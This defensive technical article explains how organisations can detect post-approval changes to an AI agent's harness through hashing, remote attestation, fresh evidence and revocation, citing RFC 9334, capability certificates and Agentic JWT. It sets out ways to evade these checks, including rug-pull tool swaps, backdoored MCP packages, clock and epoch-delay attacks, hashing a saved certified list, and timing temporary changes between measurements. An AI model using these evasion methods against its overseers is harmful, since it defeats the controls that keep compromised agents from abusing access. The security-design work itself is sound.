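# Attestation freshness and fast revocation for AI agents whose harness can change after deployment

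## Agents, harnesses and the proof of what is running

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called the harness, that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and calling other services. An organisation normally examines an agent before giving it access to anything valuable, and the access then lasts for minutes, hours or months. If somebody alters the harness during that time, the altered agent keeps the access that the organisation meant for the original. Remote attestation is a way to check from a distance what a system is running. Freshness is the requirement that this check describe a recent state, and revocation is the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. Together, they limit how long an altered agent keeps its access.

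Writers on agents broadly agree on what a harness is, but less on what it includes. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It includes in the harness the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any task), the tools and their descriptions, the control loop, and hooks (ordinary code that runs at fixed points whatever the model outputs). In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) also include the sandbox and the permission rules, but exclude the model's weights and whatever the agent works on, such as the codebase it edits. The documentation for Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

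The same model can do very different things in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also report a preliminary OpenAI finding that its models' measured propensity to compromise systems outside the scope of a cybersecurity test can be more than a hundred times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in the company's research set-up. OpenAI made that measurement itself, on a single evaluation, so the factor may not apply elsewhere. Still, approving only the model leaves out a good part of what makes an agent safe or dangerous.

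### A tool that changes at noon

A coding agent at a software company might have two privileges. It can write to the company's main repository, and it can deploy new code to the live service that customers use. The repository host and the deployment service enforce these privileges by checking the credential sent with each of the agent's calls, then accepting or refusing the call. Services that do this are called enforcement points.

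The harness may apply its own permission checks and policy rules before a tool runs, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes. But those rules are part of the harness, which can change, and an attacker who can replace a tool may be able to edit a rule too. The attacker cannot reach the check at the service, at least at first.

In the morning the company's security team reviews the agent, approves it and issues its credentials. One of the agent's tools runs the project's tests. At noon an attacker replaces that tool. The new version still runs the tests and reports the results, but it can also misuse the agent's credentials, if it can reach them, or return text that steers the model into making a harmful change itself.

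A similar attack in September 2025 targeted email instead of code. Postmark, an email delivery company, warned that someone had published a fake package under its name, postmark-mcp, built up trust over 15 versions, and then added a back door in version 1.0.16 that copied users' emails to an outside server. The back door was a single added line. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the package may have been harmless for only two days. Koi Security, the firm that found the back door, pointed out that an AI assistant sending email through the tool had no way to see the hidden copy, and that the tool reported success.

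The "mcp" in the package's name stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Under this protocol, the operator of a tool server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the client has no built-in way to detect the change. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists several variants, including poisoned descriptions swapped in after an audit and malicious updates to software the tool depends on. Harnesses can also change without an attacker. Gertler and colleagues observe that they change between releases, between runs, and even within a run when agents edit their own tools and configuration.

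*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested six frontier agents against tool servers that behave honestly for a while and then turn malicious, and found the agents substantially susceptible.

The morning's approval therefore cannot establish the state at noon. It was a judgement about particular files at a particular time, and the credentials issued from it record that judgement, so they do not change when the tool is replaced.

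### Hashes, signatures and tokens

To notice the replacement, a service needs a short description of the harness that changes whenever the harness does, such as a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns an input of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different input that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

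The security team can therefore hash the harness when it approves the agent and keep the result as a reference value. Anyone can later repeat the hash over the same components and compare the result, called the harness digest, with the reference value. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is a corrected typo or a back door. A match shows only that the hashed components are unchanged.

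A digest that arrives over a network is only as trustworthy as its sender, and a digital signature helps the recipient check who that is. The signer has a pair of mathematically linked keys: a private key, kept secret, that produces signatures, and a public key that anyone can use to check them. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that their content is true. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines hashing and signatures to establish agent identity. Each agent has a key pair, uses the SHA-256 hash of its public key as its identifier, and signs every request with its private key. An impostor with a different key cannot produce a signature that matches the identifier.

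Signatures also secure the tokens that agents present to services. A token is a credential that records what its holder may do, and it is commonly signed and given an expiry time. A bearer token works for whoever presents it, so a thief who copies it gains the owner's access. A key-bound token carries a reference to a public key, and the service accepts it only with a new signature from the matching private key, so a thief cannot use the token alone. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade-press account of advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives DPoP, a scheme of this kind, as a way to reduce the risk of another party using a stolen token.

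Key-binding protects against stolen tokens, but it does little about the tool that changed at noon. The agent still holds its own token and private key, and its signatures are still correct.

### Remote attestation

The deployment service lacks proof of the harness's present state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general architecture for supplying such proof. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. It prescribes no message format, but it defines three roles that fit the coding agent well.

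In the example, the attester is the machine or container that runs the agent. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues a signed attestation result. The relying parties, here the repository host and the deployment service, use that result to decide whether to grant a request.

An attester that reports on itself could report false measurements, so the RFC divides it into two parts. The attesting environment measures the target environment and signs the results. It must be isolated from the target environment, because a replacement tool that could reach the measuring program or its signing key could keep reporting the morning's digest. The isolation may be just a separate process, or it may be dedicated hardware such as a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the rest of the machine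 cannot tamper with running code.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies hardware attestation to agents. A wrapper program containing safety checks runs in a protected environment and takes the developer's agent as a secret input. Each response comes with a signed document that includes a measurement of the wrapper and a hash of the response. The measurement identifies the wrapper that ran, but the agent stays private and could change without changing the measurement.

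Suppose the coding agent is about to deploy. RFC 9334 describes two routes for the proof, called the passport model and the background-check model.

In the passport model, the attesting environment hashes the harness, signs the digest and sends this evidence to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the digest matches the reference value, and returns a signed result called an attestation token. The agent stores the token and attaches it to its deployment request. The deployment service already holds the verifier's public key, so it can check the token without contacting anyone, apply its own policy and carry out the deployment. The agent can show the same token to the repository host. This is quick and tolerates a short outage of the verifier. However, a token from before noon still passes after noon, because its signature is genuine and the signed statement was true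 when the verifier signed it.

In the background-check model, the agent sends evidence rather than a result with its request. The deployment service forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it, receives the result and then decides. If the attesting environment took the measurement after noon, the digest no longer matches and the service refuses. The verifier can exclude evidence from the morning by requiring all evidence to include a nonce, a random number sent for that request. The drawback is that the service must call the verifier for every decision, so requests wait or fail when the verifier is down.

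The RFC also allows the relying party to do the verifier's work itself. Nguyen and Husain's design is close to this. The agent's identity token lists the approved model, tools and prompt hash, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiving organisation compares the two.

Neither route removes the gap between measuring and acting. Birkholz and colleagues concede that the attester's state might change immediately after it generates the evidence. The aim is only to make the evidence as recent as the relying party requires.

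### Who, what, may it, and should it

At 12:05 the deployment service receives a call from the coding agent. Four separate questions affect whether it should accept the call, and products and papers on agent security often treat them as one.

The signature is correct and the key belongs to the agent, so an identity check gives the same result as it did in the morning. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes more generally that an agent can present a valid identity while running a compromised model. Many organisations lack even this level of identification. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which give a service very little information about which agent is calling.

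The altered agent still has permission to write to the repository and deploy. NIST's tenets for agent identity call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Narrow permissions reduce the damage an altered agent can do, but an agent whose job is to deploy needs permission to deploy.

Attestation answers the question of what an agent is running, the only one of the four questions whose answer is certain to change when the harness does. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, attacks with a tampered tool failed 81% of the time without the attestation check and every time with it. Attacks that secretly substituted the model never failed without the check and always failed with it. Conditions in the simulation were easier than they would be in a real deployment. The check ran inside the same process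 as the agent, and only once, when a request first entered the federation. It also identified the tool by its module and function name, so a tool whose code had changed but whose name had not might well pass.

An unmodified harness does not guarantee that an agent is behaving well. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study agents on shared supercomputers that fall under an attacker's control through instructions hidden in the data they read. Such an agent has valid credentials and legitimate permissions, and its harness may match the reference value exactly. Their system, AEGIS, monitors the agent's actions at the operating-system level and compares them with limits derived from its task. Checking once a second, it detected all four kinds of attack they implemented, with a median delay of less than a second. Li and colleagues call this behavioral attestation, although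 "attestation" usually refers to a system's state, not its conduct. This kind of monitoring can miss a modified harness while the agent's actions stay within those limits. For example, it would not detect a replaced tool that has so far only run the tests.

### From change to enforcement

When the attacker replaces the tool at noon, the harness no longer matches its reference value. Nobody has a record of the change until the attesting environment next takes a measurement, so the company can't learn of it through attestation before then. That measurement may happen seconds later or, if the machine measures only at start-up, not until the next restart.

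The verifier receives the new digest and finds the mismatch. The organisation then has to decide whether to refuse the agent its next token or withdraw the one it already holds. Some organisations will let software decide, and others will want a person to look first. The decision has to reach the services that accept the agent's calls. It can reach them through a message to each service, an entry in a list they download, or the absence of a new token when the old one expires.

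The last step is enforcement. The repository host may begin to refuse the agent's calls while the deployment service is still accepting them. The exposure window is the time from the change to the last action that a service carries out on the altered agent's authority, so its length depends on the slowest service the agent can still use. Refusing new calls also doesn't undo earlier actions. A deployment that went through at ten past twelve stays live until somebody finds it and rolls it back.

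## What counts as a change to the harness

If the security team included the tool's code in the hash, the harness digest changes when the attacker replaces the tool at noon. If the team hashed only the tool's name and description, the digest stays the same and the deployment service can't detect the replacement from the digest.

### Computing the digest

To compute the harness digest, a program needs a fixed list of components and fixed rules for writing them out. Without such rules, two programs can store the same settings differently. JSON, the usual text format for such settings, doesn't fix the order of a record's fields, and programs vary in how they write spaces, decimals and accented letters. Any of these differences would give an identical agent an unrelated hash. A canonical form removes them by allowing only one way to write the same content.

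*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) gives a complete procedure for hashing an agent, though it is an Internet-Draft, which is a work in progress and not a standard. A program first collects the agent's identifier, prompt template, tools and configuration, such as the model's name and how random its output may be. It then makes the prompt's line endings uniform and removes blank lines and the spaces at either end of each line. Finally, it sorts the tools by name, writes the whole record as canonical JSON and applies SHA-256, which gives a string of 64 characters.

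Even with a recipe, two honest parties can end up with different digests. The draft's text requires a canonical form without optional spaces, but its sample code calls a standard Python function that inserts them and uses different field names from the text. A client built from the text and a server built from the code would therefore compute different digests for every agent, including unmodified ones. The tidying step also hides some real changes. Indentation rarely matters in ordinary prose, but in a prompt that contains nested rules or a Python example, moving a line to the left can change what the model does without changing the digest.

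For the coding agent, a practical method would be to hash each file separately, list every file's name and hash in sorted order, and then hash the list. If the team keeps the list as well as the final digest, it can see which component changed. The team should build the list from a rule such as "every file in these directories", which should cover the control loop, hooks and permission rules as well as the prompt and tools. If the list were limited to a fixed set of file names, an attacker could add a hook in a new file without changing any listed hash.

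### Capability-bound certificates

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, builds a credential around a digest of this kind. Zhou observes that a language model receives tool definitions and user messages in the same form, as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), but the software around the model can tell them apart. Tool definitions determine which actions are possible, and the conversation determines which of them the agent chooses. Zhou calls this the capability-context separation. The capabilities are the model, the tools and their permissions. They seldom change, and Zhou requires new authorisation from a person or organisation whenever they do. The context includes the conversation, the user's instructions and the agent's memories. It changes at every interaction, so Zhou leaves it out of the digest and keeps signed records of each agent's inputs and outputs.

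The certificate extends X.509, the format that websites use to prove their identity. It identifies the agent and its issuer, holds the agent's public key and has a start and end date. To these Zhou adds the model's provider, name and version, limits on what the agent may access and delegate, a commitment about how reproducible its output is, and a skills manifest. A "skill" here is simply a tool. Each entry in the manifest contains the tool's identifier, its version, a hash *h* and its permissions. For an open-source tool, *h* is the SHA-256 hash of the source code. The manifest as a whole then gets its own hash:

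H_cert = SHA-256(canonical list of (identifier, version, *h*, permissions) for every tool)

When the agent requests access at time *t*, the same calculation over its current tools gives H(*t*). The agent may have access only if H(*t*) = H_cert. For the coding agent, the noon replacement changes *h* for the test runner and therefore H(*t*).

Verification has four phases, and the verifier refuses the agent if any of them fails. The verifier first checks each signature in the certificate chain, from a root it trusts down to the agent, and confirms that no issuer passed on more authority than it had. Next it compares the hash of the current tools with the certified hash. It then checks that the credential the agent requests is not too sensitive for the agent's trust level, and finally that nobody has revoked the certificate. The replaced test runner causes the hash comparison to fail even if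 nobody has revoked the certificate, provided the verifier receives a true account of the current tools.

Zhou reports that the basic version takes 97 microseconds on an Apple M2 computer. Signatures in the certificate chain account for nearly all of that, at about 33 microseconds each. Hashing a manifest of 10 tools took 5.1 microseconds, and hashing one of 100 tools took 51.6. These times cover sorting, encoding and hashing the entries, so a system that also re-read every tool's source code at each request would probably take longer. Adding a log entry for each call brought the total to about 0.62 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical tool call. An enhanced version, which takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify, lets an agent prove to another company that its tools match without revealing all of them. Both versions are fast enough to run on every call.

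In a test with five agents making real calls to Claude models, the system detected all seven attacks that Zhou tried, including an added tool and a replaced one, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. Zhou chose the attacks and built the detector, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The algorithm does not fully support one of the formal claims, that the verifier denies every request after the hash has differed from the certified value. Its four phases keep no record of earlier mismatches, so an attacker who restored the original tool before the next request would pass.

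### The checksum in Agentic JWT

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) adds a similar hash to OAuth, the framework many online services use to issue and accept access tokens. JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens. The developer first registers the agent by sending its prompt, tools and configuration to an authorization server, which computes and stores the hash. A small library inside the agent's process then recomputes the hash and sends it with each token request. If it matches the latest registered value, the server issues a token containing the agent's identifier, the hash and, optionally, the agent's current step in an approved workflow. If it doesn't match, the server returns an error and the developer has to register the changed agent.

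The two designs cover different parts of the harness. Zhou's certificate has no field for the system prompt, so an attacker could rewrite the prompt without changing the manifest hash. Goswami's checksum includes the prompt, but in the 2026 draft it leaves out the tools' code by default. This default, which the draft calls shallow, covers only each tool's name, description and parameters, so that developers can update a tool without registering the agent again. But if an attacker replaces a tool's code and keeps its name, description and parameters, the checksum stays the same and the server goes on issuing tokens.

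An optional deep setting adds the tool's source code to the checksum, with comments and formatting removed. It would detect the replaced test runner if the attacker edited the tool's main function. However, Goswami's sample code reads only that function's source, so an attacker who edits a helper function in another file, or a library that the tool imports, leaves the deep checksum unchanged too. To detect these edits, the hash would have to cover the tool's whole package and its dependencies.

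The 2025 paper also describes a separate checksum for the whole client application, which could cover the control loop. There is little evidence yet of how well the design works in practice. Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every attack request in a demonstration with four agents, but leaves the full results to a later publication.

### Hard cases

The table applies both hashes to eight changes that could happen after an approval. The last column gives the answer a company protecting a repository and a live service would want.

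| Change after approval | Zhou's manifest hash | Goswami's checksum, default setting | Should the digest change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Changes | Changes | Yes |
| Same tool name, different local code | Changes | Stays the same | Yes |
| Same public description, different code on a remote server | Stays the same | Stays the same | Yes, but the company can't read the code |
| Edited system prompt | Stays the same | Changes | Yes |
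| Edited skill file | Changes if the manifest lists it | Changes only if its text is in the prompt template or a tool description | Yes |
| Edited memory file | Stays the same | Stays the same, unless its text is in the prompt template | Only if the file holds standing instructions |
| Different model | Stays the same, but a separate field names the model | Changes if the configuration names the model | Yes, or a separate check should fail |
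| Prompt injection | Stays the same | Stays the same | No |

A new tool is the easiest case, because it lets the agent do something nobody reviewed. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace.

Memory and skill files are harder to classify. A skill is usually a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It works like an extension of the system prompt, so the digest should cover it. Zhou counts memories as context and treats their absence from the hash as an advantage, since an agent that saves a note after each task would otherwise lose its access each time. But some agents load a memory file at the start of every session and follow whatever it contains. An attacker who adds "skip the security tests before deploying" to that file changes the agent about as much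 as one who edits the system prompt. Otsuka and colleagues, by contrast, count a persistent file of values and goals, such as the SOUL.md file of the agent OpenClaw, as part of what identifies an agent, alongside its system prompt and tools.

Splitting the file would resolve most of this problem. Standing instructions could go into a file that the digest covers and only approved people can edit. The agent's own notes could stay outside the digest, and the harness could present them to the model as information instead of instructions. However, the model may still treat a sentence in its notes as an instruction.

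Swapping the model changes the agent even if every file in the harness stays the same. Both designs can record the model's name, although Goswami's draft makes the configuration that contains it optional. In one of Zhou's tests, the certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5, and comparing the names exposed the swap. A name is weaker evidence than a hash because a provider could serve different weights under the same name, but a company that reaches the model through a provider's interface can't hash the weights.

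Zhou proposes replaying recorded prompts and comparing the new output with the old, character by character. How useful this is varies greatly between models. With randomness set to zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own earlier output at 98.7% of character positions on average and Kimi K2.5 at only 16.9%, while outputs from different models matched at 11.4%. Zhou also derives a limit on how often a substitute model that passes the checks could still fail. If it passes *n* independent replay checks, then with confidence 1 − α it would fail on at most 1 − α^(1/*n*) of prompts drawn from the same source. Fifty passes at 99% confidence leave up to about 9% of prompts on which the substitute could behave differently, which is ample room for a back door triggered by a single rare phrase.

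Zhou trained back doors into three small open models, and replay detected about 99% of them with ten prompts. But these back doors also changed the models' ordinary answers, which matched the originals at just 5.7% of positions. Zhou accepts that a more careful attacker might make a substitute that is harder to detect.

A prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the agent reads, should not change the digest. The harness is the same, and a digest that covered everything the model reads would change with every message. In practice, the harness is harder to separate from its input, because it often builds the final prompt by inserting user input and tool results into a template. Goswami hashes the template and applies rules about what may fill the gaps, but concedes that legitimate insertions are difficult to distinguish from injections and that the approach still needs testing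 in a range of real situations. Zhou's records can help an investigator trace an injection afterwards, but stopping one requires narrow permissions and monitoring of the agent's actions. But if the injected text leads the agent to install a tool or edit its own permission rules, the harness has changed, and the digest should change too.

### Remote tools with an unchanged description

Many tools run on someone else's servers. The company can't hash code it can't read, so for a closed tool Zhou hashes the public description (the tool's name, version, and input and output formats). Zhou acknowledges that this method is limited, because the server's operator writes the description and can change the code without changing the description.

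Whether a manifest reveals a change to a tool can depend on where the tool's code runs. Users installed the malicious postmark-mcp package, so its code was available to measure. Its version number and source code both changed when the back door was added, and a manifest containing either would have changed too. On a hosted server, the operator could have added the same back door without changing the published description or version number.

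Zhou suggests that replay can detect changes in a closed tool's behaviour. This works when the tool's output changes, such as when a search service starts returning different results for the same query. Replay would have missed the Postmark back door, which left the tool's reported result unchanged. Replaying a call can also do harm, since it can send a second email or repeat a deployment.

A company that needs better assurance could run a fixed copy of the tool on its own machines and include that copy in the digest. It could instead ask the operator for attestation evidence about the server, but if the code is closed, it would still rely on the operator to say which digest is good. If neither is possible, the company is safer assuming the tool may change at any time and limiting the data and credentials that reach it.

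### Approvals that outlasted what people approved

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw of this kind in 2025, which researchers called MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). A shared project could contain a configuration file listing tool servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a server once and did not ask again if the command changed. A person with write access to the project could add a harmless entry, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then substitute a different command that would run on their machines. Version 1.3 of Cursor fixed the flaw by asking for approval again whenever an entry changes. Storing a hash of the whole entry at approval and checking it before each start would have the same effect.

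*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and argues that two literatures study this problem separately. One covers the gap between checking something and using it, and the other covers threats to the Model Context Protocol. In both, a system validates a state and then acts on it after the state may have changed.

Rashidi also confirmed two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, in which the order of events was the reverse of Cursor's. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. The other flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project extract data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user had confirmed trust. Comparing the project with an approved digest could not have helped, because nobody had approved anything yet. In such cases,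 the harness should load nothing from a project until someone has approved it. These flaws also blur the distinction between a harness and the codebase it works on, so the digest should include any file in the repository that the harness reads as configuration or runs at start-up.

### Who supplies the list

All of this assumes that the verifier receives an accurate hash. Zhou's verification algorithm takes the current list of tools as an input. In the enhanced version, the agent computes its own hash and attaches a cryptographic proof that it equals the certified value. The proof doesn't establish that the agent computed the hash from the tools it is actually running. A modified harness could keep a copy of the certified list and hash that instead.

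Goswami's design has the same weakness. At registration the server computes the checksum from the full configuration, but when the agent later requests a token, the server receives only a finished checksum and compares it with the stored one. Every token the agent has received contains that checksum, so it isn't secret. Goswami treats the library that computes the checksum as tamper-proof and has it also send a checksum of itself. But an attacker who replaces the library can make the replacement send the original library's checksum. The paper mentions an optional profile that uses hardware attestation, and a company that expects attackers to reach the agent's process would need something like that.

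A gateway between the agent and its tools is a partial solution. It checks every call that passes through it, so it can refuse a call to an unlisted tool whatever list the agent reports. Zhou built such a gateway, and it detected all five attacks in a demonstration. But a gateway can't inspect the inside of a tool that runs on the agent's own machine, such as the test runner. For local files, the isolated attesting environment has to find and read the components itself, without relying on the harness to identify them.

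The reference value needs protection as well. Every enforcement mechanism in Rashidi's survey relies on the policy writer being honest. Goswami's server accepts the most recently registered checksum, and the draft suggests automating registration as part of the build and deployment process. The coding agent can write to the main repository and deploy from it. If the registration script is in that repository, an attacker who controls the agent could register the modified harness, and its digest would then match the reference value.

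## Fresh evidence and changes between measurements

Suppose an isolated attesting environment on the coding agent's machine finds and hashes every component of the harness, and no attacker can alter the reference value. When the deployment service receives a call at 12:05, it still has to determine how old the digest is. A digest from 11:55 matches the reference value, but it describes the harness before the attacker replaced the test runner.

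RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish the age of evidence: timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers. With each, the recipient estimates when the attester produced the evidence and compares its age with a limit the recipient has chosen. The deployment service can also use these methods to check the age of an attestation token, which matters because the verifier may have changed its policy or reference values since issuing the token.

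### Three ways to date evidence

With timestamps, the attesting environment reads its clock, adds the time to the evidence and signs both. The verifier subtracts that time from its own clock's time and accepts the evidence if the difference is below its limit. The deployment service then checks the token's age or expiry time in the same way. These ages add up, so if the verifier accepts evidence up to 60 seconds old and the service accepts tokens up to 60 seconds old, a deployment can depend on a measurement made two minutes earlier.

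This method needs synchronized clocks, and the limit has to allow for the largest permitted difference between them. An attacker who can change the attester's clock can bypass the limit. For example, shortly before noon, the attacker could set the clock ahead, collect evidence marked 12:05, replace the tool, and submit the evidence at 12:05. Hardware protection does not always prevent this. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many trusted execution environments only have a clock outside the protected area, which the code inside can't trust.

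A nonce lets the verifier check freshness without synchronized clocks. The verifier generates an unpredictable number and sends it to the attesting environment, which includes it in the evidence and signs the result. The verifier checks that the number is the one it sent and uses its own clock to measure how long the reply took. An attacker who doesn't know the number can't prepare the evidence in advance. This adds a round trip, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the reply arrives or the time limit passes. The nonce dates only the signature. RFC 9334 calls this date "rough" because the verifier can't tell whether the attester created the signed values a moment ago or hours earlier.

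With epoch identifiers, a distributor sends the same identifier to every attester and verifier and replaces it at intervals. The attesting environment puts the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier checks that it is current. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each agent. Since identifiers don't reach everyone at the same time, a verifier normally accepts a few recent ones, and it needs to accept more where network delays are long or epochs are short. With 60-second epochs and a verifier that accepts the current and previous identifiers, evidence can be almost two minutes old.

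An attacker who forges epoch identifiers can hold all the participants in one epoch indefinitely, so that old evidence never expires. Blocking the identifiers makes an honest agent's evidence look stale, and the agent loses access. Delaying them is more useful to someone attacking the coding agent, because a verifier that has not yet received the new identifier will accept evidence from before noon. Signatures prevent forgery, and a suitable transport protocol can reveal missing or reordered messages, but Birkholz and colleagues concede that these measures do not stop the delay attack.

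A system can combine nonces and timestamps. If the attesting environment has a tamper-proof clock that shows a different time from the verifier's, one exchange of nonces can establish the difference, and both sides can use timestamps from then on.

### The Epoch Markers draft

RFC 9334 leaves the format of an epoch identifier open. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines several formats and calls the distributor of the identifiers the Epoch Bell. The formats may still change, though the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) intends the draft to become a standard. Version 05 appeared in July 2026 and expires on 4 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. An April 2026 listing, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, gives February 2026 as the target for the working group's final review and shows that the draft already had a shepherd,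 the person who guides a document through approval.

Some markers contain an ordinary timestamp, while others are opaque values, lists of values to use in order, or counters that only increase. The epoclet, one type of marker, suits a verifier that runs on many servers. It contains the time and an authentication code in 44 to 64 bytes. The servers share the key used for the code, so any of them can check a challenge that another issued. An epoclet records time only to the second, which is precise enough for limits measured in minutes.

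The arrangement depends on the Epoch Bell, because anyone who obtains its signing key can issue markers that make evidence look fresh. Even if the Bell is not compromised, epochs that are too short end before a distant agent's evidence arrives, and epochs that are too long let an attester create evidence while it is in a good state and release it later. With an epoch from 11:59:30 to 12:00:30, the attacker could collect evidence at 11:59:50, replace the tool at noon and submit the evidence at 12:00:20. For cases that need more certainty, the draft proposes putting a verifier's nonce next to the marker in the signed evidence. This brings back the round trip but lets many agents share one marker.

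### A new signature on an old digest

A device may measure itself at start-up, before it has a network connection, and store the digest until a verifier sends a nonce, so the evidence has a new signature but an old digest. On the coding agent's machine, the attesting environment might hash the harness at 09:00. When the verifier sends a nonce at 12:05, the attesting environment signs it together with the 09:00 digest. The nonce is right, the signature is valid and the digest matches the reference value, even though the attacker replaced the tool at 12:00. The evidence proves that the attesting environment was working at 12:05, but not what state the harness was in at that time.

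Birkholz and colleagues give a calculation that exposes the delay. The attesting environment reports how long it waited between creating a value and signing it. The verifier adds that to the time since it sent the nonce:

age of the digest = (time now − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

If the reply takes one second, the digest in the example is three hours, five minutes and one second old, which exceeds any reasonable limit. Both times in the second bracket come from the attesting environment's clock, so that clock doesn't have to agree with the verifier's. The verifier still has to trust the attesting environment to report the delay correctly.

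That report isn't needed if the measurement itself depends on the nonce. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) builds on VRASED, a system for small devices that works this way. VRASED derives a one-time key from the verifier's challenge and uses it to compute a keyed hash over the device's program memory. The calculation can't start until the challenge arrives, so the device can't answer with a stored digest. For the coding agent, the attesting environment could hash the nonce followed by the contents of every harness file. The verifier would then need a copy of the approved files, because it couldn't compute the expected answer from a reference digest alone. An attacker who controlled the measuring program could still run it on a saved copy of the original files.

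The same goes for key-bound tokens: each call has a new signature, but the digest behind it is as old as the last measurement.

### The chance of catching a temporary change

Even a fresh digest describes only the moment it was computed. Suppose the attacker replaces the test runner, lets it run once to copy some data, and restores the original six seconds later. If no measurement falls within those six seconds, every later digest matches the reference value. This is again the gap between check and use, known as the time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. It is the main subject of only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey. Much of the formal work on temporary changes concerns microcontrollers, the small computers inside sensors and appliances.

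Suppose the attesting environment takes an instantaneous measurement every *M* seconds, and a change lasts *d* seconds and begins at a random point in the cycle. The wait from the start of the change to the next measurement is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *M*. The measurement catches the change only if the wait is no longer than *d*. The probability is therefore:

P(detection) = min(1, *d*/*M*)

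If the machine measures once a minute, a change that lasts six seconds has a 6/60, or 10%, chance of being detected. If the attacker repeats the change ten times at unrelated moments, the chance of detecting it at least once rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But an attacker who only needs to copy one secret can stop after the first attempt. To detect every six-second change, the machine would have to measure at least every six seconds, and a script can replace a file, run it and restore it much faster than that.

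The formula overstates the chance of detection if the attacker knows the schedule. An attacker who makes a change just after a measurement has nearly a minute to undo it, so a six-second change is never detected. The schedule may not be hard to learn, because hashing a large harness uses processor time and reads files, which other programs on the machine may be able to observe. Measuring only when the verifier requests it does not solve the problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that the request arrives through a channel the malware can watch, so the malware can erase itself before the measurement begins.

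Measuring at random times makes it harder to pick a safe moment for a change, but how much harder depends on the distribution of the waits between measurements. The table gives the chance of catching a change that lasts six seconds under four schedules that all average one measurement a minute.

| Time between measurements | Change starts at a random moment | Change starts just after a measurement |
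|---|---|---|
| Always 60 seconds | 10% | 0% |
| Random, from 30 to 90 seconds | 10% | 0% |
| Random, from 0 to 120 seconds | 9.8% | 5% |
| Exponentially distributed, averaging 60 seconds | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A minimum wait of 30 seconds gives an observant attacker 30 safe seconds after each measurement. With an exponential distribution, the time since the last measurement gives no information about when the next one will come, so the attacker gains nothing by watching. But a change that stays in place then goes unmeasured for an average of 60 seconds, compared with 30 seconds on a fixed schedule, because a random moment is more likely to fall in one of the longer gaps. None of the schedules raises the chance above 10%, so random timing makes measurements less predictable but does not make up for taking them infrequently.

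### Scheduled self-measurement: ERASMUS

*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) separates how often a device measures itself from how often a verifier collects the results. The system, designed for unattended devices, measures memory on a schedule and stores each result as a record containing the time, a hash of the memory, and an authentication code computed over both with a secret key. The verifier later collects a batch of records, which gives it a history instead of a single reading.

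The records can sit in ordinary, unprotected storage. Malware can delete or damage them, but it can't forge replacements without the key. The verifier knows how many records to expect, so a missing one is a warning. The device keeps the records in a fixed number of slots and overwrites the oldest first, so the verifier has to collect each record before it is overwritten. With a measurement every minute and a collection every hour, the device needs at least 60 slots.

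Carpent and colleagues describe the two intervals as part of a system's "quality of attestation". The measurement interval determines how easily a temporary change can escape measurement, and the collection interval affects how soon the verifier learns of a change that was measured. On the schedule above, a lasting change could go unmeasured for a minute and then unreported for an hour, so the verifier might learn of it 61 minutes late. Measuring more often would shorten that delay by a minute at most.

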